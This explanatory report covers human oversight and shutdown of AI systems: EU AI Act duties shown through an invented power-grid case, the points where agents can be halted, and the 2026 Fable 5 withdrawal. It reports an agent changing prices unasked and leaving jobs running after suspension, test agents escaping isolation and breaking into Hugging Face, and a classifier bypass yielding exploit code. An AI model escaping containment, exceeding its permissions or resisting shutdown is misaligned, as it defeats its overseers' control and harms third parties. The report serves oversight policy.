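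Limits on search area and time can greatly reduce the danger to civilians. Suppose a weapon searches for military lorries, and on average one civilian lorry that it would mistake for a military one enters each square kilometre every 20 hours. The expected number of such lorries entering the search area is the area in square kilometres multiplied by the search time in hours, divided by 20.

| Search area | Search time | Civilian lorries entering |
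|---|---|---|
| 4 km² | 20 minutes | 0.07 |
| 4 km² | 6 hours | 1.2 |
| 100 km² | 20 minutes | 1.7 |
| 100 km² | 6 hours | 30 |

For a given area, shortening the search from six hours to 20 minutes reduces the danger by 94%. By comparison, a human operator who catches 80% of mistakes when the link works, but whose link works only half the time, prevents 40% of them. However, tight limits also reduce the number of real targets the weapon finds, such as enemy lorries, by the same proportion, so commanders may be tempted to loosen the limits.

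Limits on autonomous weapons work best when a target's status is unlikely to change. The ICRC wants to restrict these weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. It contrasts these with a civilian bus that temporarily carries troops before returning to civilian use. A commander's information about the bus may be out of date by the time the weapon arrives, whereas a tank remains a military object.

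People can change status even faster. A soldier who surrenders while a weapon is on its way becomes protected from attack, but the weapon might detect only a figure that matches its target profile. If nobody can observe the scene, the surrender may never become apparent to anyone with a duty to cancel the attack. This is one reason the ICRC wants a complete ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

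## High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It applies one set of duties to civilian fields as different as hiring, border control and electricity supply. The duties on monitoring, correcting and stopping AI apply mainly to systems it classifies as high-risk. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, contains the text as it has stood since July 2026.

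An invented example shows how the duties fit together. A company that runs a regional power grid buys software to protect its lines from overload. Every few minutes, the software predicts the load on each line half an hour ahead. If a line would exceed its limit, the software reroutes power or, as a last resort, disconnects some customers. In January 2028, the software begins to underestimate the load because many households have installed heat pumps since the provider trained the model.

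### Which systems count as high-risk

An AI system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product such as a lift or medical device that EU product law requires an outside body to assess before sale. The Act's detailed duties don't apply directly to AI in cars, aircraft and machinery, whose product laws are listed in Section B of Annex I.

An AI system is also high-risk if its provider intends it for a use listed in Annex III. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the eight areas are biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. A provider may conclude that a system in one of these areas poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. The provider must then document its reasons and register the system. Providers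 cannot use this exemption for systems that profile people.

According to Arthur Cox, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (19 May 2026) interpret these rules to mean that human involvement does not remove a system's high-risk status, because it does not change what a company uses the system for. A program that ranks job applicants would stay high-risk even if a recruiter made every decision. Companies therefore can't avoid the duty to provide human oversight by arguing that a human is already involved.

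The European Commission's guidelines on classifying high-risk AI systems were not yet final in early October 2026. The Act required them by 2 February, and even the draft was more than three months late. *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, a blog post by the software vendor Secure Privacy, reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year. The final guidelines will not be binding. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledge that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

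The grid software falls under the critical infrastructure category of Annex III, which covers safety components in the supply of electricity. Under the Digital Omnibus's narrower definition of "safety component", a provider would still come under the high-risk rules if a wrong load forecast could cause a dangerous overload, even if it advertised its forecasts as a way to save energy.

The Act's original preamble makes the classification less certain. It describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect it but "are not necessary in order for the system to function". On that reading, a forecast the grid needs to run might fall outside the category, even though its failure would do more harm. The example avoids this problem because the grid could run without the software, though with less protection.

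### Dates after the Digital Omnibus

| Systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as the grid | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products regulated under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Omnibus entered into force six days before the first of the original dates. The European Union justified the delay by citing the late standards and member states' slow progress in setting up the authorities and assessment bodies that the Act needs.

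Systems already on the market when the duties begin come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by a later date even if their design stays the same. A grid company that installs its software in November 2027 could use the same design for years without having to meet most of the duties described below.

The articles on incident reports and on orders by authorities have applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* and *Article 79*, two pages of an unofficial guide to the Act. They have little effect for the first sixteen months, because an authority could hardly find that the grid software breaches the rules on human oversight before those rules bind its provider.

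### The five abilities in Article 14

Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's official online text, lists five abilities the system must give its overseers.

Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor it well enough to notice anomalies. In the grid example, the evidence builds up for a week on a line with a limit of 500 megawatts (MW):

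| Evening | Predicted peak | Actual peak | Error | Room below the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 January | 440 MW | 450 MW | 10 MW | 50 MW |
| 5 January | 450 MW | 475 MW | 25 MW | 25 MW |
| 7 January | 460 MW | 495 MW | 35 MW | 5 MW |
| 10 January | 465 MW | 510 MW | 45 MW | −10 MW |

A dispatcher who compares forecasts with meter readings can see the error growing before the line overloads. The software's own alarm gives no warning, because a forecast of 465 MW does not trigger it.

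Silent failures like this have happened on power grids. On 14 August 2003, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, stopped working. The control room staff did not notice for more than an hour, and high-voltage lines failed in the meantime. The failures spread into a blackout that cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada.

The overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output. After two winters of accurate forecasts, a dispatcher who notices a gap between the forecast and the meter may well assume the meter is wrong. A paragraph in the manual would do little to prevent this. Displaying the past week's errors next to each new forecast would probably help more, but Article 14 does not prescribe a particular remedy.

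Overseers must also be able to interpret the output correctly. Suppose the limit is 500 MW and tests have shown that forecasts can be wrong by 45 MW in cold weather. If the system forecasts 465 MW on a cold day, the actual value could be anywhere from 420 to 510 MW, so the dispatcher should reroute some power. The provider can make this obvious by displaying the range instead of a single number.

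The fourth ability is to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. The dispatcher could ignore the forecast on 7 January and move 30 MW to another line by hand, or reconnect a street that the software had cut off by mistake. Reversing an output does not always reverse its effects. Reconnecting the street may come too late for a resident whose ventilator stopped.

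Finally, the overseers must be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure, so that it halts "in a safe state". It is not obvious what a safe state would be for a power grid. The table is for a hypothetical case in which a dispatcher stops the software when the line carries 480 MW and the load is rising by 2 MW a minute.

| What happens after the stop | Result for the line | Drawback |
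|---|---|---|
| The last settings stay in place | Reaches its limit after 10 minutes | The danger continues unless someone acts |
| The dispatcher takes over | Depends on the dispatcher | Needs a trained person with reliable readings |
| An automatic limit cuts the load to 400 MW | Safe | 80 MW of customers lose power, or 80,000 homes at 1 kilowatt each |

A sensible design would combine the last two rows, giving the dispatcher perhaps five minutes to take over before the automatic limit applies. After five minutes the line would carry 490 MW, still below its limit. Halting the software is easy, but the provider and the grid company have to work out beforehand what will protect the line afterwards.

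Article 14 doesn't set a maximum response time. Ten minutes may be enough for an alert grid dispatcher to respond, but when one power line fails and its load shifts to others, the next can fail within seconds, and only automatic protection is fast enough. The Act allows for this by letting providers build oversight measures into the system, as long as the measures match its risks, autonomy and context of use.

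### What "as appropriate and proportionate" leaves open

The five abilities apply only "as appropriate and proportionate". This flexibility makes sense because a stop button that acts within a second would be useful on a power grid but pointless for a program that scores scholarship applications overnight. For that program, the important safeguard is that someone can discard the scores in the morning.

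The phrase leaves the first judgement to the provider, which also pays for the controls. For most uses in Annex III, including critical infrastructure, the provider carries out the required pre-sale assessment without an outside body. A provider could decide that a full manual mode would be disproportionately expensive, and perhaps nobody would question this until an authority investigated or a customer sued.

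A provider can leave out only so much, because the phrase qualifies the list of abilities but not the basic requirement that people can oversee the system *effectively*. If dispatchers could not protect the line without a manual mode, a provider that omitted it would struggle to defend the design as compliant. No one knows yet how courts will weigh cost against effectiveness, because no case can arise until the duties apply.

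The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Police, border and asylum work, where a false match could do the most harm, is exempt if national or EU law considers this requirement disproportionate.

### Logs and instructions

Article 12 requires that high-risk systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks, monitor the system in operation and follow its performance after sale. The Act specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, so the grid software's provider decides which events are relevant. Forecasts and meter readings would be the obvious choice, because together they show when the error began.

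The provider and the deployer, here the grid company, must keep the logs they control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months may be too short for a fault that depends on the season. An engineer investigating the failure in January 2028 would want to compare the logs with those from January 2027, but a company that kept logs for only the minimum period would have deleted the earlier ones. The Machinery Regulation requires a year for comparable safety records.

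The instructions for use must state how accurate the system was in testing and which foreseeable circumstances could make it less accurate. They must also describe the oversight measures, the maintenance the system needs and any changes the provider has already planned. For the grid software, the instructions should mention wider use of electric heating as a circumstance that could reduce accuracy.

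A gap in the instructions can weaken the deployer's later duties, because the European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use". If the instructions don't require dispatchers to compare forecasts with readings, the grid company could arguably skip the comparison and still comply. A cautious buyer would agree on a monitoring plan with the provider before signing the contract.

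### The grid company's duty to suspend

Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Authority may be the hardest of these to provide in a control room. A dispatcher who has to wake a manager before turning off the software lacks the necessary authority. The Omnibus weakened the Act's general duty on staff training, which had required companies to ensure that staff knew enough about AI. According to the preamble to the Omnibus, companies now only have to take measures that support such learning. The stricter requirement for people who oversee high-risk systems remains.

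If the deployer has reason to consider that the system may present a risk even when used according to the instructions, it must suspend use, whether or not anything has gone wrong. It must also inform the provider or distributor, and the market surveillance authority (the national body that enforces the rules on products), without undue delay. The grid company very likely had such a reason on 7 January, when the error reached 35 MW and the line had only 5 MW to spare. Its dispatcher should therefore be the first to see the fault and should stop the software then, three days before the overload.

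The duty to suspend applies even when stopping a system makes things worse, as stopping an insulin pump can. If the grid company has no other way to protect its lines, it must either break the law or run the grid without that protection. It can avoid this choice only by keeping a substitute ready, such as an older forecasting program or a lower fixed limit for each line. A lower limit costs money every hour it applies, so the company also has a reason to persuade itself that the error is harmless.

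### The provider's duty to correct

If a provider has reason to consider that its system does not comply with the Act, Article 20 requires it to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, as appropriate, and to inform deployers and others in the supply chain. If the system presents a risk, the provider must also investigate the causes with the deployer that reported the problem, and inform the authority.

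In the Act, recall covers returning a system to its provider, taking it out of service and disabling its use. A provider that hosts its software online can recall it within minutes by switching off access.

Such speed could both help and harm the grid. An engineer at the provider's office might disable the software at five in the afternoon, when the line is close to its limit and no dispatcher is ready to take over. Article 20 requires the provider to inform deployers, but it doesn't expressly require a warning beforehand or a delay until they have a substitute running. The provider and deployer would have to cover this in their contract.

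Article 72 also requires providers to look for faults themselves, by systematically collecting and analysing data on how their systems perform in use, including data from deployers. For example, a provider that supplies twenty grid companies could notice that its forecasts are getting worse wherever heat pumps are spreading, even if the error at each company still looks like chance.

Every provider needs a written plan for this monitoring. The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template by February 2026. The Omnibus replaced the binding template with guidance that includes a template, due by 2 September 2027. Providers of systems listed in Annex III will then have three months to use it before their duties begin.

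### Incident reports and their deadlines

A serious incident occurs when an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a breach of fundamental rights law, or a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. A deployer that identifies one must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities, but the provider must make the formal report.

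Say that the overloaded line fails on 10 January and 200,000 homes lose power for six hours. The European Commission's *Article 73* requires a report as soon as the provider has established that the AI system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have done so. The latest permitted date depends on what happened:

| Consequence | Time limit | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harm to health or property | 15 days | 25 January |
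| A death | 10 days | 20 January |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 12 January |

The two-day limit also applies to a widespread infringement, which the Act defines to include breaches of EU law that harm the collective interests of people in at least two other member states. The European Commission's draft guidance on these reports, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), repeats this definition.

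It is unclear whether the blackout would count as irreversible, since engineers restored the power the same evening. If it doesn't, and nobody died or suffered serious harm, the provider might have no incident to report, even though 200,000 homes lost power in January. If the failure destroyed a large transformer that takes a year to replace, there would be a stronger case for applying the two-day limit.

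Another exception makes it uncertain where a provider must report an incident. If the provider of an Annex III system already has equivalent reporting duties under other EU law, the AI Act requires it to report only breaches of fundamental rights. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* explains that the Commission's draft would apply this exception to critical infrastructure under the NIS-2 Directive, the EU's cybersecurity law. NIS-2 generally requires an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident and a fuller notification within 72 hours.

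The grid company is probably covered by NIS-2, but the firm that sold it the software may not be. Article 73 makes the exception depend on the *provider's* other duties. On that wording, a grid company that had developed its own software would report the blackout only under NIS-2. If it had bought the software from a firm outside NIS-2, the grid company would report under NIS-2 and the software firm under the AI Act, possibly to different authorities.

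The provider must investigate after making its report. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This is sensible because a hasty repair could destroy evidence, but the provider need not wait for permission. A model that keeps learning from new data changes even when nobody touches it, so the provider should save a copy at once.

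### Orders from authorities

The market surveillance authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report. Even without a report, under the European Commission's *Article 79*, an authority with sufficient reason to think that a system presents a risk must evaluate whether the system complies with the Act. The article sets no deadline for this evaluation.

If the system does not comply, the authority must order the responsible company to correct, withdraw or recall it. The authority sets the deadline, which may not exceed 15 working days. If the company's response is inadequate, the authority must itself prohibit or restrict the system on the national market, withdraw it or recall it.

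Other member states and the Commission then have three months to object. If one of them does, the Commission decides whether the national measure was justified. If it was, every member state must take appropriate action against the system, so a provider that sells the same forecasting model across Europe could face action in other countries too.

A system may comply with every requirement and still be dangerous. The grid software's forecasts, for example, may have been as accurate as promised when the provider sold the system, before the heat pumps arrived. The European Commission's *Article 82* lets the authority order measures against a compliant high-risk system that still endangers people's health, safety or rights, without having to prove that the provider broke a rule.

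Under Article 80, authorities can also check a provider's claim that its system is not high-risk and fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules. Article 83 covers formal faults, such as a missing registration or safety mark. If the provider doesn't fix them, the authority must take proportionate measures, which can include a recall.

National authorities handle the grid case even if the software uses a large language model. The Omnibus gave the Commission's AI Office exclusive control over many systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, but it left out critical infrastructure. (Article 93 gives the Commission separate powers over the general-purpose models themselves.)

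### Who may allow a restart

The Act doesn't say when a deployer may resume using a system it has suspended. If no authority has issued an order, the grid company can switch the software back on as soon as it is satisfied with the repair. If an authority has ordered a recall, the company would presumably need that authority to lift the order first.

The Act requires a new assessment when a repair is a substantial modification, meaning a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. Retraining the model on data from homes with heat pumps might qualify. But the provider of grid software assesses its own product, so an outsider might not examine the repair before the restart. Even the new assessment might be unnecessary if the provider had announced in advance that it would retrain the model every autumn and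 had assessed that change.

The grid company can set itself a stricter condition. It could have the retrained model make forecasts for two cold weeks while the substitute protects the lines, and return control to the model only if its errors stay below an agreed limit. It should also record who is responsible for switching the software back on. During the 2003 blackout, the organisation that coordinated the regional grid lacked a working picture of it for much of the afternoon. To fix a data problem, an analyst had turned off the automatic mode of the program that produced the picture, and then forgot to turn it back on.

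### What guidance and standards add

*Companies developing compliance with requirements* (2025), a guide from Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, goes through Article 14 paragraph by paragraph. AESIA developed it with companies and experts in a pilot scheme for testing the Act. The guide isn't binding, and AESIA plans to update it to reflect the Omnibus.

The guide distinguishes three forms of oversight. People can take part in every decision, which AESIA considers impossible or undesirable in many cases. They can monitor the system and intervene when necessary. They can also supervise its overall activity and decide whether, when and how to use it. At a grid company, for example, a dispatcher monitors the software and intervenes, while management decides whether it should run during a cold spell.

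AESIA also advises, as a rule of thumb, that the less oversight people can exercise over a system, the more demanding its testing and governance should be. This helps interpret the phrase "as appropriate and proportionate". A provider may give dispatchers fewer controls where events move too fast for them to respond, but it should then have better evidence that the automatic protection works.

One of the guide's measures for keeping overseers alert is "forced error". A grid company could, for example, insert a false forecast into a training exercise and time how long the dispatchers take to question it. The result would show whether a particular team notices mistakes, a measurement that the text of Article 14 does not require. The guide also describes an insulin pump that proposes a wrong dose because a physical fault has corrupted its readings, and no doctor checks the dose before the patient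 receives it.

ISO/IEC TS 8200, a 2024 specification on the controllability of automated AI systems, gives more technical advice. It covers whether people can observe and change the system's state, how control passes between system and human and what time and resources this takes, how to deal with uncertainty during the transfer, and how to test all this. On the grid, the transfer time would include the minutes a dispatcher spends working out which lines are in danger.

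The specification treats taking control as a process that can fail halfway, whereas Article 14 mentions only a button "or a similar procedure". Engineers could use the specification to plan and test the five-minute handover in the example. But it is not a harmonised European standard, so following it does not create a presumption of compliance.

The European standards bodies are writing a standard, prEN 18229-1, that could create this presumption. It covers logging, transparency and human oversight. In December 2025, AESIA described it as still under development. Even a finished standard creates the presumption only once the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Until then, each provider has to justify its own reading of "safe state".

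### Whether an authority can press the button

Article 14 of the Act requires a stop button for the deployer's overseers, but the Act gives no public authority the power to press it directly. Nor does it require a connection through which an official could halt a running system. For a power grid, this is probably wise, because an official would know less about the lines than the dispatcher, and a remote switch would be an attractive target for attackers.

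Authorities can stop a system by ordering a recall, which includes taking the system out of service and disabling its use. A recall can therefore end the use of software that is already running in a control room. For real-world tests of AI systems, the Act explicitly allows the authority to suspend or terminate a test if it learns of a serious incident.

The Act comes closest to giving an outside body the power to stop a system in its rules on police use of live facial recognition in public places. In urgent cases, police may start using it before a court or independent authority has approved it, but they must request approval within 24 hours. If the request is rejected, they must stop immediately and delete the data and results. The Act thus specifies who decides and what happens to the system and its output, which it does not do for power grids.

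The power to order a recall has a gap for software that a company develops for its own use. The Act defines recall as a measure against a system "made available to deployers", and a grid company that wrote its own software never supplied it to anyone. An authority could still order the company to bring the software into compliance. A court might well read the definition broadly enough to cover such software, but it would be better not to depend on that reading.

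Slowness is a more serious weakness. If the provider takes the full 15 days to report the blackout and the authority then takes the full seven, the first official measure comes 22 days after the lines failed. EU product law also normally gives a company at least ten working days to comment before an authority decides, although authorities can skip this step when health or safety makes the matter urgent.

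For some high-risk systems, an authority's order may come soon enough even if it takes a few weeks. A hiring program that unfairly rejects one applicant in fifty does its harm gradually, so an order after three weeks prevents most of the harm it would have done in a year. A faulty system on the power grid does its harm within minutes. An authority can then keep it from returning to service or spreading to other companies, but only the dispatchers can stop it in time. If they are too slow, the only protection is whatever safeguards the provider and the grid company built in beforehand.

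## General-purpose AI models and software agents

The grid software in the last example runs in one control room, where the dispatchers can reach everything they may have to stop. General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, run in data centres and serve many customers at once. Some customers use these models to build software agents. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) defines AI agents as systems that take actions by themselves to pursue complex goals, with only limited human oversight.

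An agent works in a loop. The model proposes a step, and an ordinary program carries it out with a tool such as a web browser or a payment service. The program then sends the result back to the model, which proposes the next step. Different companies often run the model, the program and the tools, so several of them may have to act to stop the agent.

### Where someone can halt an agent

| Place | Who can act there | What stops | What may continue |
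|---|---|---|---|
| Model service | The model's provider | Everyone's use of the model through that service | Ordinary programs that agents have already started |
| Account | The provider | One customer's use of the model | The same, and that customer's agents on other models |
| Credentials | Whoever issued the password or key | The agent's access to one system | Its access to other systems |
| Tools | The company that deploys the agent | One kind of action, such as payments | Whatever the agent does with its other tools |
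| Cloud host | The company that rents out the servers | Programs on those servers | Programs on anyone else's servers |

The broadest ways to stop an agent also do the most harm to others. If a provider shuts down a whole model service because of one faulty agent, hospitals and banks that use the same model lose it too. Cancelling a single password harms almost nobody else, but it blocks only one of the agent's means of access.

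Even suspending the account may not stop the agent, because many companies configure their programs to switch to a second provider's model when the first does not respond. The agent could then carry on within seconds. A capable model may also resist being stopped, so the people in charge cannot rely on it to comply.

### Jobs that outlive the agent

Suppose an online shop tells an agent to clear out last year's headphones, which cost the shop €40 each and sell for €50. At 14:00 the agent writes a short script that lowers the price by €1 every hour, and starts it on the shop's server. It also books advertisements at €200 an hour, and plans to stop both when the price reaches €45.

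At 16:00 the manager notices that the agent has changed prices without asking. She has the model provider suspend the shop's account, and the agent stops at once. The script contains no AI, so it keeps running, and so do the advertisements.

| Time | Price | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | €50 | The agent starts the script and the advertisements |
| 16:00 | €48 | The provider suspends the account |
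| 19:00 | €45 | The agent would have ended both jobs |
| 01:00 | €39 | The shop begins to sell at a loss |
| 09:00 | €31 | The manager discovers the script |

If the shop sells 100 pairs an hour, it loses €3,600 on the headphones between 01:00 and 09:00. The advertisements cost another €3,400 after the manager thought she had stopped everything. She made matters worse by stopping the agent first, because only the agent would have ended the jobs it had started.

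A better procedure would follow a set order, like the shutdown of a chemical reactor. The manager would first stop the script and the advertisements, and then the agent. But if the agent were attacking another company's computers, she would have to stop it immediately and look for its remaining jobs afterwards.

Either way, she needs a list of those jobs. EU trading rules require a firm to know which algorithm placed each order, and a company could likewise label every job with the agent that started it. It could also make each job expire unless the agent renews it. A script that needed renewal every hour would have ended by about 17:00. But expiry is unsuitable for jobs that other people depend on, such as a nightly backup, because they would stop without warning when the agent stopped.

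### Why nobody can recall downloaded weights

Every stopping point in the table depends on some company still controlling the model or the things it uses. That control is lost once a developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because the weights and a description of the model's structure together make up the complete working model.

A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. Anyone can download it in about 19 minutes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection and then run it on their own hardware without contacting the developer again. The developer can delete the original file and cancel the licence, but neither step disables the copies already downloaded. If 10,000 people have downloaded the model and 99% of them obey a request to delete it, 100 copies remain, and their owners can make more.

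In early 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and someone posted them publicly about a week later. Meta's takedown requests removed some of the links, but the company could not retrieve the copies.

Corrections have the same limitation. Tesla could correct its cars remotely because they were connected to the company, but someone who has downloaded a model can ignore a safer version or remove the safeguards from the old one. A cloud host can stop copies on its own servers if it knows about them. Once the model is published, its developer cannot stop any other copies.

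### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic kept the weights of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to itself, so it could withdraw both models within hours when the US government intervened in June 2026. It had released both models on 9 June. They share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Anthropic released Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small number of organisations that defend computer systems. It released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests.

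On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic employees who are foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details of the security concern. Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to comply.

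The order left American citizens free to use the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A company can usually block a country by checking where a connection comes from, but this does not establish the user's citizenship. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for everyone, and Lawfare called the practical effect a "global kill switch". Hundreds of millions of people lost access, though Anthropic's other models kept running.

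#### The government's grounds

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With their method, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He said it rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). He said the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) assesses such risks. No other departments had reviewed the order, and Kessler said this kind of letter did not require their review. According to Tech Jack Solutions, White House adviser David Sacks claimed that Anthropic had refused to fix a critical vulnerability, which Anthropic disputed.

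The legal basis was weaker than the speed of the order suggests. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June. The department cited a rule that covers military intelligence users from particular countries, including Russia and China, but it restricted foreigners of every nationality. The department also relied on a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology.

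It is less clear whether a foreigner who sends a prompt and receives a reply has received an export. US rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country. But Fable's users never see its weights or source code, and the department's earlier rules treat cloud computing as a service outside export control. The government could reply that people can train a rival model on large numbers of Fable's answers, so access gradually gives the technology away. The article's counterargument is that people can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rules on releases to foreigners in the United States exempt finished programs. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order on similar grounds.

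#### Anthropic's objections and the return

Anthropic complied but disputed the evidence. It argued that the bypass was narrow, had produced no harmful result, and gave users nothing they could not get from other public models. It added that applying the same standard to the whole industry would essentially halt all new releases of the most advanced models. Anthropic still wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

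| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June | The government issues its order, and Anthropic withdraws both models |
| 26 June | The government approves the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the export controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The main technical change was a new classifier, which according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) blocks the technique from the Amazon report in more than 99% of cases but also flags harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models, faster warnings about bypasses, and more staff and computing power for joint research. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables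 the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, also reported that the restrictions had ended. S&P Global described the reversal as partial, possibly because Mythos 5 was at first available again only to organisations the government had approved.

Anthropic later tested eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the same exploit demonstration. If those tests were sound, the withdrawal removed very little danger, since attackers could use another model. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it wanted the withdrawal reversed, but the government has published no findings that contradict it.

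Critics also objected to the procedure. CEPA, a think tank, asked who decides that a threat is serious enough, on what quality of evidence and through what process. It also warned that allied governments relying on American models could lose access to them overnight. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argued that all software has vulnerabilities that need patching, so finding one is not a national security crisis.

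Anthropic and the department negotiated the conditions for the models' return while the models were offline. The government had not announced in advance what the company would have to prove, whereas the 737 MAX had to pass a formal recertification.

### Who stopped the intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking abilities of about 1,200 agents with reduced safeguards. The agents were supposed to stay isolated from one another and from the internet, but they got out, and about 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

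Hugging Face's security staff, helped by their own AI agents, detected the intrusion and stopped it at their end. They did not know who was behind it and had no help from OpenAI or any authority. According to Perez, OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents four days later.

Blocking an attack in this way protects only the victim that does it. Hugging Face could shut the agents out of its own systems, but it did not control the model, accounts or servers they ran on, so it could not have stopped them from moving on to a company with weaker defences. During the attack, an official with full legal power to shut down the agents would not have known which company to call.

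### What the EU can demand of a model's provider

The EU AI Act regulates general-purpose models separately from the systems companies build on them. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. The shop's pricing agent is outside the listed high-risk uses, so Article 14 would not require it to have a stop function.

The Act's strictest duties for models apply to those with "systemic risk", which it presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Under Article 93, the European Commission may request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, where necessary and appropriate. It may also request measures to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk in the EU. A provider that does not comply can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide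 annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had these enforcement powers since 2 August 2026.

Article 93 of the EU AI Act is better suited to a slow-moving danger than to an emergency. The Commission's AI Office may first open a structured dialogue with the provider, and the Commission can then make the provider's commitments binding instead of ordering a withdrawal. The article sets no deadlines and no conditions for a model's return to the market. It also refers to the "recall" of models, although the Act defines recall only for AI systems. The Commission could end official distribution of downloadable weights in the EU, but copies already downloaded would remain.

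The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives providers a voluntary way to show that they meet their duties. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise they must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall it, as necessary. The companies set the level of acceptable risk themselves, so the Code mainly obliges them to follow their own criteria.

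Signatories must also report serious incidents. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of model weights, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Code's requirements for preventing the misuse of agents go much further than the Act's. They also warn that dividing enforcement between national authorities and the AI Office could delay intervention. In the shop's case, a national authority might be responsible for the agent and the AI Office for the model.

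### Korea, Vietnam and China

South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization provides for the "emergency shutdown" of intelligent information services. As Perez notes, this operates only when an agency requests it, so an official must learn of the danger in time. The country's newer general AI statute, the AI Basic Act, has been in force since 22 January 2026 and requires developers of the largest systems to monitor and respond to safety incidents. It also lets the science ministry order a company to stop or correct a violation.

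Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, requires developers and providers to urgently fix, suspend or withdraw a system and notify the authorities when a serious incident occurs. Those who deploy or use the system must record and report the incident. The authorities can require a suspension, a withdrawal or a new assessment. This approach suits fast incidents better than Korea's because the company need not wait for a request, though it still depends on the company recognising the incident as serious.

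China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI mainly regulate content. A provider that discovers unlawful content must stop generating and transmitting it, correct the model and report the matter. If a customer uses the service for unlawful activities, the provider must respond with measures such as a warning, restrictions or suspension. The authorities can order a provider to suspend its service if it refuses to correct a violation or if the violation is serious. These powers cover services that companies offer to the public in mainland China, so an internal test like OpenAI's would fall outside them.

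### Reporting duties in California and New York

The two leading US state laws on advanced models require companies to report incidents but give no official the power to stop a model. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

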